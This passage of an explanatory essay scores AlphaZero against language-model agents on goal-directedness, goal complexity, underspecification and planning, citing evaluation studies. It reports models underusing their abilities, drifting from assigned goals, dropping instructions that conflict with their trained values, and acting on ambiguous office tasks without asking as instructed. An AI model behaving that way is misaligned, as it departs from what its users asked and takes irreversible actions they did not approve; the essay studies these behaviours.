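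A broader definition could still give the frozen program some credit. Lassiter and Bent include adjusting behavior to fit new conditions, and AlphaZero adjusts its play after every move by its opponent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) explain in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* why such cases have no single answer. A fixed rule for choosing actions is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. The stricter reading is more useful for a learning axis, because under the looser one even a pocket calculator is adaptive, since its output changes with each new sum.

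Language models have the same division between training and use. A model's parameters change during training and normally stay fixed while an agent works. The coding agent fixed its leap-year function because the error message was in its input, and its model did not change. A scaffold can make such improvements last by saving notes for later sessions. Bent gives the lowest level of learning to an assistant that updates its record of a user's preferences, which a scaffold can do without retraining the model.

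### Whether any boundary is the right one

Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference, which includes a choice of boundary between the agent and its surroundings. For a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

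The objection counts against the idea that the choice is entirely arbitrary, but scores can be objective without a uniquely correct boundary. A train passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, and either measurement can be right or wrong. Likewise, once the scorer fixes the boundary, it is a matter of fact whether the network's parameters change or a human approves each action. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but the purpose of the scoring usually determines the choice. A regulator assessing a product needs to include its permissions and supervision, and a researcher comparing ways of learning needs to include training.

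### The scoring record

Before scoring a system, the scorer should record its version, tools, permissions, supervision, task and time window. The table lists these details for two illustrative cases, an AlphaZero chess match with the kind of supervision that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe for AlphaGo, and a coding agent at work.

| Entry | AlphaZero in a chess match | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
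| Version | Chess network after 700,000 training steps | Exact model release, reasoning effort and scaffold version |
| Tools and computing | Tree search, four chips, one minute per move | File editor and test runner |
| Permissions | Any legal move | Edit one folder and run tests, with no internet access |
| Supervision | Operators start and end games and handle faults | User reviews the finished code |
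| Task | Win one game against Stockfish | Write a function that passes the tests |
| Time window | One game, with fixed parameters | One session, with no memory of earlier ones |

A longer record could follow either of the two agent indexes. Casper and colleagues used 33 fields for each system, and Staufer and colleagues used 45. The newer index distinguishes between finding no information about a feature, confirming that the feature is absent, and deciding that the question does not apply. A scorer who leaves a blank in all three cases may mistake poor documentation for a missing ability.

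Catalogues can also be too coarse. Casper and colleagues put different releases of a system, and versions built on different models, under one entry. This keeps the catalogue manageable, but the SWE-bench results suggest that such versions can perform very differently. Public records may not be enough to separate them. Liu and colleagues found that only 61 of the 134 submissions had a single usable label for the model. The information may also be spread across several parties, since the developer knows the model, the deployer chooses the tools and standing instructions, and the user sets the goal.

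Capability and deployment need separate scores. Capability is what the recorded system can do when testers give it full use of its tools, and deployment is what it does under its real permissions and supervision. For example, Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot's Breeze agents need human approval for their actions by default, but can run without it when a change in the data triggers them. Two customers' agents could therefore have the same capability for autonomy but very different autonomy in use. Their index describes the most capable version that a customer could readily set up, so its entries are closer to capability than to deployment. Similarly, AlphaZero could play game after game unattended, but in a match it waits for an operator to start each game.

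Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call profiles "dynamic" and ask when one agent becomes a different one. They favor regular reappraisal for each deployment. A practical rule is to start a new record whenever an entry in the current one changes, and to check every axis that the change could affect. If the coding agent gets permission to publish its code without review, its directness of impact needs a new score even though the model is the same.

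### An unfair comparison and its repair

Suppose someone scores AlphaZero on everything in the 2017 paper and Claude on a single chat session without tools. AlphaZero gets credit for three games, for learning each one from scratch and for playing without human help throughout training. Claude gets no credit for learning, because its parameters stay fixed during the chat. It also scores low on directness of impact, because it affects the world only through the user, and on autonomy, because it waits for each message. AlphaZero looks more agentic on several axes, but the comparison is between three training runs, each using thousands of chips, and a few minutes of conversation.

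To repair it, the scorer has to choose the same level for both systems.

| Level | Game agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | AlphaZero algorithm learning through self-play | Pretraining followed by reinforcement learning |
| Trained model alone | Chess network without search | Bare model |
| Working system | Chess network with search | Model with a given scaffold |
| Deployed system | Program in a match with its operators | Agent with its actual permissions, users and supervision |

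A chat window counts as a working system, since it is a model with a very simple scaffold. AlphaZero has no close counterpart to a team of language-model agents, because its two sides in self-play compete rather than divide up a task.

If the scorer is interested in agents at work, the fair comparison is between AlphaZero's chess network with its search and a particular language model in a particular scaffold, each doing one task with fixed parameters. AlphaZero then loses credit for learning and for playing shogi and Go. The language-model agent gains credit for changing files directly and for working through several steps without a new message. If the scorer is interested in learning, the comparison should include both training processes.

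It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and compare one chess network with everything developers have built on Claude. This would credit a single system with the tools, permissions and achievements of many products.

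## Scoring goal-directedness, goal complexity and underspecification

Three of the axes concern goals and are easy to confuse. *Goal-directedness* is how consistently a system pursues its objective, *goal complexity* is how demanding the objective is, and *underspecification* is how much of the task is left unstated.

A system can score high on goal-directedness, goal complexity or underspecification and low on the other two. A thermostat constantly pursues its target temperature, but the target is very simple, and engineers have fixed exactly when it should switch the heating on. A student with an essay due tomorrow has a far more complex goal and can choose how to reach it, but may be less goal-directed and spend the evening tidying the kitchen instead.

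### Habit and calculation in AlphaZero

AlphaZero fits Chan and colleagues' definition of goal-directedness almost perfectly, because its designers trained it to achieve one quantifiable objective. Silver and colleagues' training method rewards only the result of the game. The program gets no credit for winning quickly or with extra pieces, so a move that seems to a spectator to waste time may still be a good one.

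Dung's entry test requires only minimal goal-directedness. The high level requires *goal-directed control* of behavior, which Dung contrasts with *habitual control*, where a system has learned which actions tend to work in which situations and picks them without representing what they will lead to. Under goal-directed control, a system represents the value of outcomes separately from the links between actions and outcomes, then combines the two to calculate each action's expected value and takes the best one. For example, a chess player who always recaptures a piece because recapturing usually works is acting out of habit, while a player who declines because they see that recapturing would lose the queen is using goal-directed control.

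AlphaZero combines habit-like control with calculation. The network's move probabilities resemble habits, since they reflect which moves tended to do well in similar positions. The search calculates where each move could lead and what result to expect. Dung suggests inspecting a system's algorithm as one way to tell which kind of control it has. By that test AlphaZero reaches the high level, though the network alone, choosing its most probable move, would not. Dung's own table, however, lists a chess engine only as a minimal example.

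Dung's other test is behavioral and comes from animal research. In an *outcome devaluation* experiment, researchers train an animal to work for a food and then make the food unattractive. An animal that keeps working for it is acting out of habit.

An equivalent test for AlphaZero would be to start counting draws as losses. A human player told of the change would immediately start avoiding drawish positions. If programmers changed only the score that AlphaZero's search gives to finished games, it would avoid draws that the search could reach, mostly late in the game. Its opening play would hardly change, because the network learned its values when a draw was worth 0. The network would need retraining, because a prediction of 0 may mean either a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing, so the old values cannot be converted. AlphaZero therefore calculates over the continuations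 it examines but relies on something like habit to judge the positions where they end, which is a reason to score it near the top but not at the very top.

AlphaZero's goal also stays the same from one decision to the next. In an essay on agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues call this property *coherence* and judge that AlphaGo has more of it than humans do. They also say that AlphaGo has far fewer *degrees of freedom*, meaning options to choose between. A person can abandon a game of Go to answer the phone, but AlphaGo can only choose its next move.

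### Whether language-model agents use their full ability

Nobody can tell from a language-model agent's design how strongly the goal in its instructions will govern its behavior, so the score has to come from experiments.

Failure at a task is weak evidence by itself, because an agent may simply lack the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measured how much of its ability a model puts to use. Their formula is

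GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

where *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of choosing at random, and *R*\* is what the model would achieve if it fully used its relevant abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than chance.

One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked, but every measurement contained a random error. Everitt and colleagues tested measuring as a separate task and used the results to simulate *R*\*. A random pair of blocks is 15 cm high on average. If a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm, but its actual towers average 16.5 cm, its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring allows.

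In other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while random disturbances changed their actions and irrelevant text interrupted them. The experiment covered eight models, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks.

Most of the models did not use their full ability. The two best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring, though the shortfall was too small to be certain. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, commented that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower from the inaccurate measurements. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still performed below its full ability.

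The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. The order was similar in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower, except for the Gemini models. However, all the tasks involved toy blocks. Everitt and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their output short, which would compete with the goal of measuring carefully.

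Newer models also differ in how well they apply their abilities. In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, on simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. They used each model's scores on standard tests of understanding, knowledge and reasoning to predict how well it would carry out the steps of a banking task. Claude Fable 5 scored 70.7 out of 100, above its predicted 62.7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.8, below its predicted 68.5.

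These gaps are relative because the predictions came from other companies' models, so a model that does better than predicted may still be performing below its full capability. But the gaps do not seem to come from chance differences between conversations. When Guo and colleagues restarted three models from identical points, Gemini 3.1 Pro violated the task's policies most often and Claude Fable 5 only occasionally. A general instruction to check the constraints did not change that order.

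An agent can also pursue its goal faithfully but with a mistaken picture of its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, navigate to a target square on a grid. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. They then trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one.

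This suggests that the model was often heading for the target using an inaccurate map of the grid. The figure probably overstates the effect, because with only four possible moves, some would match by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, so the reconstruction is an imperfect guide to what the model represents.

The same experiment found that the model had something close to a habit of going for keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target in all 100 runs. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which no longer had any use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward it. In a third layout, with two equally short routes, it took the one with the useless key about two-thirds of the time. They tentatively suggest that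 the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in its instructions did not always override the association. AlphaZero's network may have equally misleading habits, but its search can correct them before it moves. A language model can do something similar by reasoning in text first, but this one did so and still sometimes went for the useless key.

### Whether language-model agents keep to the goal

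An agent may also start on the right goal and move away from it, which researchers call *goal drift*. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a simulated stock portfolio to manage and told them either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions. The agents then received news articles and emails that pushed them toward the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. The drift score measured how much less of the budget agents invested in line with their assigned goal than in a run without this pressure. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2.

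They tested four models with 20 random variations each. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift for every model, and the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Drift increased as the agents' records grew longer and the agents became more prone to continue patterns from them, which again looks more like habit than calculation.

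Later models do much better under the same kind of pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) adapted the simulation with clearer instructions and tested models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model except GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for comparison, kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations.

That stability was fragile. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and then had another model take over its portfolio and record. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with step-by-step reasoning turned on, typically identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version with a planned change of goal partway through. If AlphaZero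 took over a chess game from a weak player, it would inherit a bad position but would still search for the best result available.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had models maximize profit for 15 steps, then replaced the instructions with an emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also switched when reasoning was on. It would be odd to score the models that failed to switch as more goal-directed, because they were following their own past behavior instead of their current goal.

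Agents may also drift toward some values more readily than others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) covers three coding agents and three pairs of conflicting values. It reports that the agents readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up security or privacy. Violations tended to increase over time, particularly under pressure.

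Chan and colleagues define goal-directedness in terms of a particular objective. By that definition, such an agent is less goal-directed than AlphaZero, because its objective depends on which values a task happens to touch. The agent is arguably still highly directed toward values from its training instead of its instructions. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss this, because it measures pursuit of the stated goal.

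In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues divided models' errors into *bias*, the same mistake every time, and *variance*, mistakes that differ from run to run. A high share of bias could indicate consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, while a high share of variance suggests that the errors serve no goal. Larger models had a lower share of variance in some experiments but not in others, and the researchers concluded that scale alone was unlikely to eliminate inconsistent errors.

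### Goal complexity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade goal complexity on six levels.

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| GC.0 | Pursues no goal, so it is not an agent |
| GC.1 | Pursues a single goal in a fairly direct way |
| GC.2 | Pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions |
| GC.3 | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly |
| GC.4 | Handles many subgoals, possibly difficult ones, that it must balance and put in order |
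| GC.5 | Does all of this, generates its own goals without limit and interprets underspecified objectives |

"Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance" places AlphaGo at goal-complexity level GC.2, because it has the single goal of maximizing its chance of winning but needs a complex sequence of moves to achieve it. AlphaZero's goal has the same structure, so it belongs at GC.2 too. The paper places ChatGPT-3.5 at GC.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at GC.4, the same level as a self-driving car, which has to balance safety, speed and passenger comfort.

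ChatGPT-3.5 outranks a program that beat the world's best Go players because these levels are based on the structure of a goal, not its difficulty. Shavit and colleagues do count difficulty for a human, along with the range of goals.

AlphaZero scores extremely high on difficulty because it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a result far beyond any human player. It scores very low on range because the chess network can only play chess. Shavit and colleagues give no rule for combining the two. Their example of answering questions about law and programming does not help, because the system with the harder goals also has the wider range.

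Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's explanation of complexity is also broader than their levels. They compare a goal to a maze that becomes more complex as it gains steps, choices at each junction and size. By that comparison Go is enormously complex, and they mention its vast number of possible variations. They also suggest several mathematical measures, two of which give opposite answers for chess. If complexity is the length of the shortest description of the goal, chess is simple, since a few lines are enough to define checkmate. Chess is very complex if the measure is the computing effort that the goal requires, because the effort needed to play perfectly grows exponentially with board size.

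The levels themselves depend mainly on subgoals, so a scorer who uses them should follow that criterion and record difficulty separately.

### Whether subgoals in a search should count

GC.2 may still seem too low for AlphaZero. Winning at chess usually involves intermediate aims, such as controlling the center or winning a piece. Dung accepts "capture the opponent's queen" as a useful description of what a chess program is trying to do. If these aims count as subgoals, AlphaZero could reach GC.3 or even GC.4, since strong play involves balancing attack against defense and doing things in the right order.

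However, these subgoals may exist only in the observer's description. AlphaZero's search compares continuations by their expected result. If the best continuation wins the opponent's queen, the program plays the first move of that continuation, but nothing in the procedure marks the queen as a target. After the opponent replies, the program searches again. If a different continuation now looks better, it switches to that one, and it has no earlier aim to give up. It can reuse part of the previous search, but that part contains only positions, visit counts and average evaluations.

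A language-model agent can have subgoals in a more literal sense. A coding agent may write a list of them into its record, such as reproducing the error, fixing the function and then updating the documentation. A user can read the list, and the agent can refer to it in later steps or drop one item and keep the rest.

Counting implied subgoals would also make the scale much less useful. GPT-OSS-20B always fetched the key when a locked door blocked its way, but an ordinary route-finding algorithm would do the same, because every route to the target includes the key. If every necessary intermediate state counted as a subgoal, almost any program that needs several steps would reach GC.3, and very little would remain at GC.2, the level for systems like AlphaZero that have one goal and a complicated way of reaching it.

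The same standard should apply to language models. A written subgoal is good evidence only if it affects what the agent does next. Gemini 1.5 Pro's comment about measuring the blocks again was a written subgoal, but the model never acted on it.

AlphaZero's score could reasonably change to GC.3 if researchers found in its network representations of particular intermediate targets that guided its moves over several turns. Its search procedure alone does not justify that score.

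For language-model agents, GC.4 is reasonable but not secure. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel based their score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a description of its abilities rather than a test. The banking tasks come closer to a test, because the agent has to meet a customer's request while following rules about identity checks, confirmation and bank policy. Guo and colleagues scored how well each model ordered its actions to respect these dependencies, and the results ranged from 65.2 to 84.3 out of 100. Scores for choosing the right action at each step were much lower, between 34.0 and 59.6, so even the best models were considerably better at arranging the subgoals than at carrying them out.

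### Underspecified means and underspecified goals

A task can have underspecified means, where a system is told what to achieve but not how, or an underspecified goal, where the system also has to work out what the person wants. Chan and colleagues' axis covers only underspecified means. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include underspecified goals in GC.5.

The start of a chess game shows how much freedom AlphaZero has in pursuing its goal. White has 20 legal first moves, and nobody gave AlphaZero advice about openings. During self-play, it discovered and frequently played each of the 12 openings that people play most often. The designers specified the search procedure and the format in which the network receives the board, but not which moves to play.

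AlphaZero's goal, by contrast, is fully specified. The rules determine whether a position is checkmate, and the designers set the value of a draw exactly halfway between a win and a loss. It does not need to infer whether its user would prefer a safe draw to a risky attempt to win, and it has no way to take that preference into account.

How much choice of method a language-model agent has depends on the task. A user could tell a coding agent to change a particular line and run a particular test, which leaves almost nothing open, or could ask it to make all the tests pass. Chan and colleagues define underspecification by what a system can accomplish without a concrete specification, so detailed instructions in one run do not by themselves lower the score. The score would be lower only if the agent failed without those instructions.

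Unlike AlphaZero, language models have also learned from a huge number of human explanations of how to do things. This training helps them, though it doesn't specify the means for any particular task.

Requests to language-model agents often leave the goal open as well. Suppose a user asks an assistant to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email to a colleague, and the mailbox contains two emails from Alice with that subject. Forwarding an email takes only one tool call, but the request doesn't specify which email the user wants. The assistant can look for clues in the conversation, but if there are none it should ask, because it would otherwise be guessing and the user could not undo the forward.

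*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on office tasks. In 45 of the 201 tasks, the request was ambiguous and the correct response was to ask before changing anything, as the instructions explicitly told the models to do. The models acted without asking in 38.8% of these cases, ranging from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2.

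The models acted without asking in 10.6% of cases where the ambiguous item stood alone, and in 76.1% of cases where it belonged to a linked structure, such as an email thread or a series of meetings. The scoring was strict, because any change made before asking counted as a failure even if it did no harm. But the models had been told to ask, so when they failed, they had either missed the ambiguity or ignored the instruction.

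People sometimes underspecify goals by leaving out what seems obvious. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user never said that the ingredients should come from a nearby shop or cost less than a flight, because a human assistant would not need to be told.

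Current models handle ordinary requests much better than this. In the banking tasks, Guo and colleagues scored whether an agent's later decisions respected the customer's goal, including its constraints and conditions for success. The 15 models scored between 62.6 and 81.1 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest.

An underspecified goal can also make an agent look less goal-directed than it is. In the stock-trading simulation, Menon and colleagues compared instructions with and without an explicit requirement to use the whole budget, including money already tied up in stocks. GPT-5-mini had trouble keeping to the goal when this requirement was omitted but kept to it consistently when it was stated, so some of the apparent drift probably came from reading the task differently. Evaluators should therefore state the goal as clearly as possible when testing goal-directedness, and deliberately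 leave it open if they want to test how an agent interprets it.

These results also reveal a problem with GC.5, which requires a system both to interpret underspecified objectives and to manage many difficult subgoals. A system can do the first without the second. ChatGPT-3.5 could often make sense of a vague question, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it only at GC.3. Interpreting vague requests is not enough to place a language-model agent at GC.5, since the level also requires it to generate its own goals without limit. The scorecard should therefore list the ability to interpret underspecified objectives separately, so that the comparison includes it.

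### Which system scores higher

| Property | AlphaZero playing chess | Language-model agent | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Near the top | Moderate to high, depending on the model and situation | AlphaZero |
| Goal complexity: difficulty for a human | Very high | Very high for the strongest models | No clear difference |
| Goal complexity: range of goals | Very low | High | Language-model agent |
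| Goal complexity: Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels | GC.2 | About GC.4 | Language-model agent |
| Underspecified means | Very high | High | AlphaZero, slightly |
| Underspecified goals | None | Moderate to high | Language-model agent |

AlphaZero scores higher on goal-directedness than language-model agents, but it has not been tested in the same way. A language-model agent has to keep to its goal while reading text that may contain other goals. AlphaZero is consistent partly because it receives only a chess position, which cannot introduce a competing goal. This is a good reason not to treat its score as an achievement, but it does not change the score, because the axis measures how consistently a system pursues its objective and not how difficult that was.

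The objection is stronger if goal-directedness includes the ability to take on a new goal, which MacDermott and colleagues call *retargetability* and list as a separate dimension of agency. A user can give a language-model agent a different goal in one sentence, while AlphaZero needs retraining even if only the value of a draw changes. A scorer who included retargetability might reverse the first row of the table, but would then be counting language-model agents' flexibility twice, since the range of goals already covers it.

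## Scoring long-term planning

The planning axis measures how far ahead a system looks and how well its actions fit together over time. A system can pursue a goal faithfully and still think only one step ahead. For example, a chess player who always captures the most valuable piece available is trying to win, but an opponent who notices the habit can leave a piece as bait.

### Two abilities in one definition

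Chan and colleagues define long-term planning as making decisions that depend on one another over time "and/or" making predictions over a long horizon, so either ability is enough for some credit. A climate model gets credit for forecasting decades ahead, though it makes no decisions. A robot that has to unlock a door before it can carry a parcel through it gets credit for making dependent decisions, even if it never predicts more than a minute ahead.

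Dung adopts this definition but applies it to what a system can do, whereas Chan and colleagues apply it to what its designers built or trained it to do. Dung's version suits language models better, because any planning ability they get from pretraining is a by-product.

Dung also sets a minimum requirement, a *learned sensitivity to instrumental value*. A system has it if it has learned to treat some outcomes as good because they make a later, desired outcome possible. For example, giving up a knight to open a path to the enemy king is worthwhile only because of what follows. The sensitivity has to be learned because a hard-wired sequence of steps shows no flexibility.

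AlphaZero easily meets the minimum. Its only reward comes at the end of the game, so earlier positions matter only for the outcome they lead to, which the network learned to estimate. Deep Blue is harder to score because it also searched ahead, but people wrote both its search and its evaluation function. On a strict reading, its planning would not count towards agency at all. Language-model agents pass if their training included tasks with a checkable outcome. For example, an agent gets no reward for reproducing a bug alone, but doing so helps it fix the program and pass the tests.

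Both kinds of system pass, so the comparison depends on the higher degrees of planning, which Dung describes as producing coherent plans over long time scales. Scoring these degrees requires a unit for the length of a plan, and the two research fields use different units.

### One move of AlphaZero's search

AlphaZero's designers specified its planning procedure in full. Each simulation follows the moves with the highest sum of average value *Q* and exploration bonus *U* until it reaches a new position for the network to evaluate. Silver and colleagues, in the AlphaGo Zero paper, give the complete formula for the bonus:

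*U*(*s*, *a*) = *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(Σ *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

Here *P* is the network's probability for move *a* in position *s*, *N* is the visit count, the sum is over the visits to all moves *b* from *s*, and *c* controls how much the search explores. The program applies the rule at each position along the line, choosing moves for both players. In a match it then plays the move with the most visits, but during training it sometimes picks others, in proportion to their visits, to vary the games.

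The square root makes the search return to moves it has rarely tried. Suppose there are three candidate moves after 100 simulations, and *c* is 1.25.

| Move | *P* | *N* | *Q* | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.123 | 0.223 |
| B | 0.3 | 35 | 0.16 | 0.104 | 0.264 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.208 | 0.228 |

The next simulation follows B, although the network initially rated A highest. B's bonus shrinks with each visit, while C's slowly grows. If B's average stays at 0.16, C has the highest sum after 13 more simulations. The search then visits C again, which can correct the average if the first five visits were misleading.

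In practice *c* grows with the number of visits to a position. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero uses the same constants for board games as AlphaZero, and by their formula *c* is about 1.3 after 800 visits and 5.2 after a million. Long searches therefore explore more widely as well as more deeply.

During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move, which took 40 milliseconds in chess, 80 in shogi and 200 in Go. In the 2017 matches, Silver and colleagues recorded it searching about 40,000 positions a second in shogi and 80,000 in chess. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., *Science*, 2018) gives 60,000 a second for both games, in matches that allowed each side three hours plus 15 seconds per move.

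The *Science* paper also follows one decision in a game against Stockfish as the search grows from 100 simulations to a million. AlphaZero considered pushing one pawn but eventually pushed a different one. The network stayed the same throughout, so the change came entirely from the additional search.

A program that examines more positions does not always plan better. Stockfish examined 60 million positions a second, a thousand times as many as AlphaZero, and lost their match. It also lost when AlphaZero had only a tenth as much thinking time.

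### Depth, game length and clock time

AlphaZero's planning horizon can mean the depth of its search, the number of moves in a game or the time on the clock.

The depth of a search depends on how many moves it tries at each turn. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a search of nearly five million positions that tried them all equally would cover four half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player) and part of the fifth. If it tried only three moves at each turn, the same number of positions would cover 13 half-moves. AlphaZero's search is highly selective and follows some lines much deeper than others, so no single number describes its depth.

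The network evaluates the positions where the search stops by predicting the final result, which may be a hundred moves away. This is the long-range prediction described in the second half of Chan and colleagues' definition. In several games against Stockfish, AlphaZero sacrificed pieces for a long-term advantage.

AlphaGo Zero's foresight was uneven during training. In Go, a *ladder* is a chain of forced captures that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn to read ladders early because each step is obvious, but AlphaGo Zero learned to read them only much later in its training. A long sequence that is easy for a person can therefore be hard for a program that is superhuman at most other things.

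The number of moves in a game does not measure how far ahead an agent plans. AlphaZero won the longest of the ten sample games in the 2017 paper, which lasted 117 moves, but it searched again at every turn, so it need not have planned 117 moves ahead.

Clock time is an even worse measure of planning. A game of that length would take almost four hours if both players used a full minute per move, but under ten seconds at the training speed of 40 milliseconds per move.

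These measures can differ widely, as they do in MuZero's Atari experiments. A game could last up to 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames, which is 27,000 decisions at one every four frames. But Schrittwieser and colleagues discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward 231 decisions away, or about 15 seconds of play, counted half as much as an immediate one.

Search also helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go. Its Atari performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations per decision, and it played well even with one. An agent can therefore act for half an hour, making thousands of decisions, with very little explicit planning.

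### Lookahead inside the network

A game agent's network may look ahead too, not just its search. Leela Chess Zero is an open program that works much like AlphaZero, but its network is a transformer, like most language models. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off Leela's search and examined the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass.

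"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses chess puzzles chosen to be too hard to solve from a quick impression of the board. Out of 900,000 puzzles, it keeps the 22,500 or so that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate, so a player has to foresee the rook move to understand why the knight move is good.

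The researchers looked for traces of the later move inside the network. They ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the internal activity for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If the network's choice changed a lot, the activity for that square held important information. The landing square of the third half-move, such as the rook's checkmate, mattered most, apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands. Replacing its activity in one of the middle layers typically cut the probability of the right move from, say, 50% to 13%. This effect was more than three times as large as the effect for the most influential of the other 61 squares.

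Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Zeroing one number in it, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier identified the best third half-move from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy.

This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. But the researchers chose puzzles that were likely to require looking ahead, and they do not claim that the network does so in every position. Sacrifices were also overrepresented in the puzzles, and the effects were weaker when the opponent did not capture on the square of the first move.

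Later work extends and complicates the finding. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines, but that this ability varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that such a network "forgets" and concludes that learned priors, which are closer to habits, override the lookahead.

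A network without search should therefore get some credit for planning, but much less than the full program. AlphaGo Zero loses more than 2,000 Elo points without its search, which suggests how much the explicit planning adds. Language models have no built-in search either. Leela's network shows that training alone can produce lookahead, although this doesn't mean that any particular language model has it.

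### How METR measures a time horizon

A language-model agent has no search tree whose depth a scorer could estimate. The best-known substitute is the *time horizon* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they take a skilled person.

METR first has people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. If nobody succeeded, it uses an estimate. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR records whether they succeed, however long they take. The analysis fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

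*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the human time, *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For an agent with a horizon of 12 hours and a *k* of 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. A company that needs work to succeed four times out of five should therefore think of this agent as having a horizon of three hours.

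A time horizon is measured by how long tasks take a human, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon may have finished its tasks in far less than 12 hours.

### The 2026 figures

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had reached about five hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is wide because the set contains few very long tasks, the human times for those were often guesses, and the best models were already solving nearly all the tasks.

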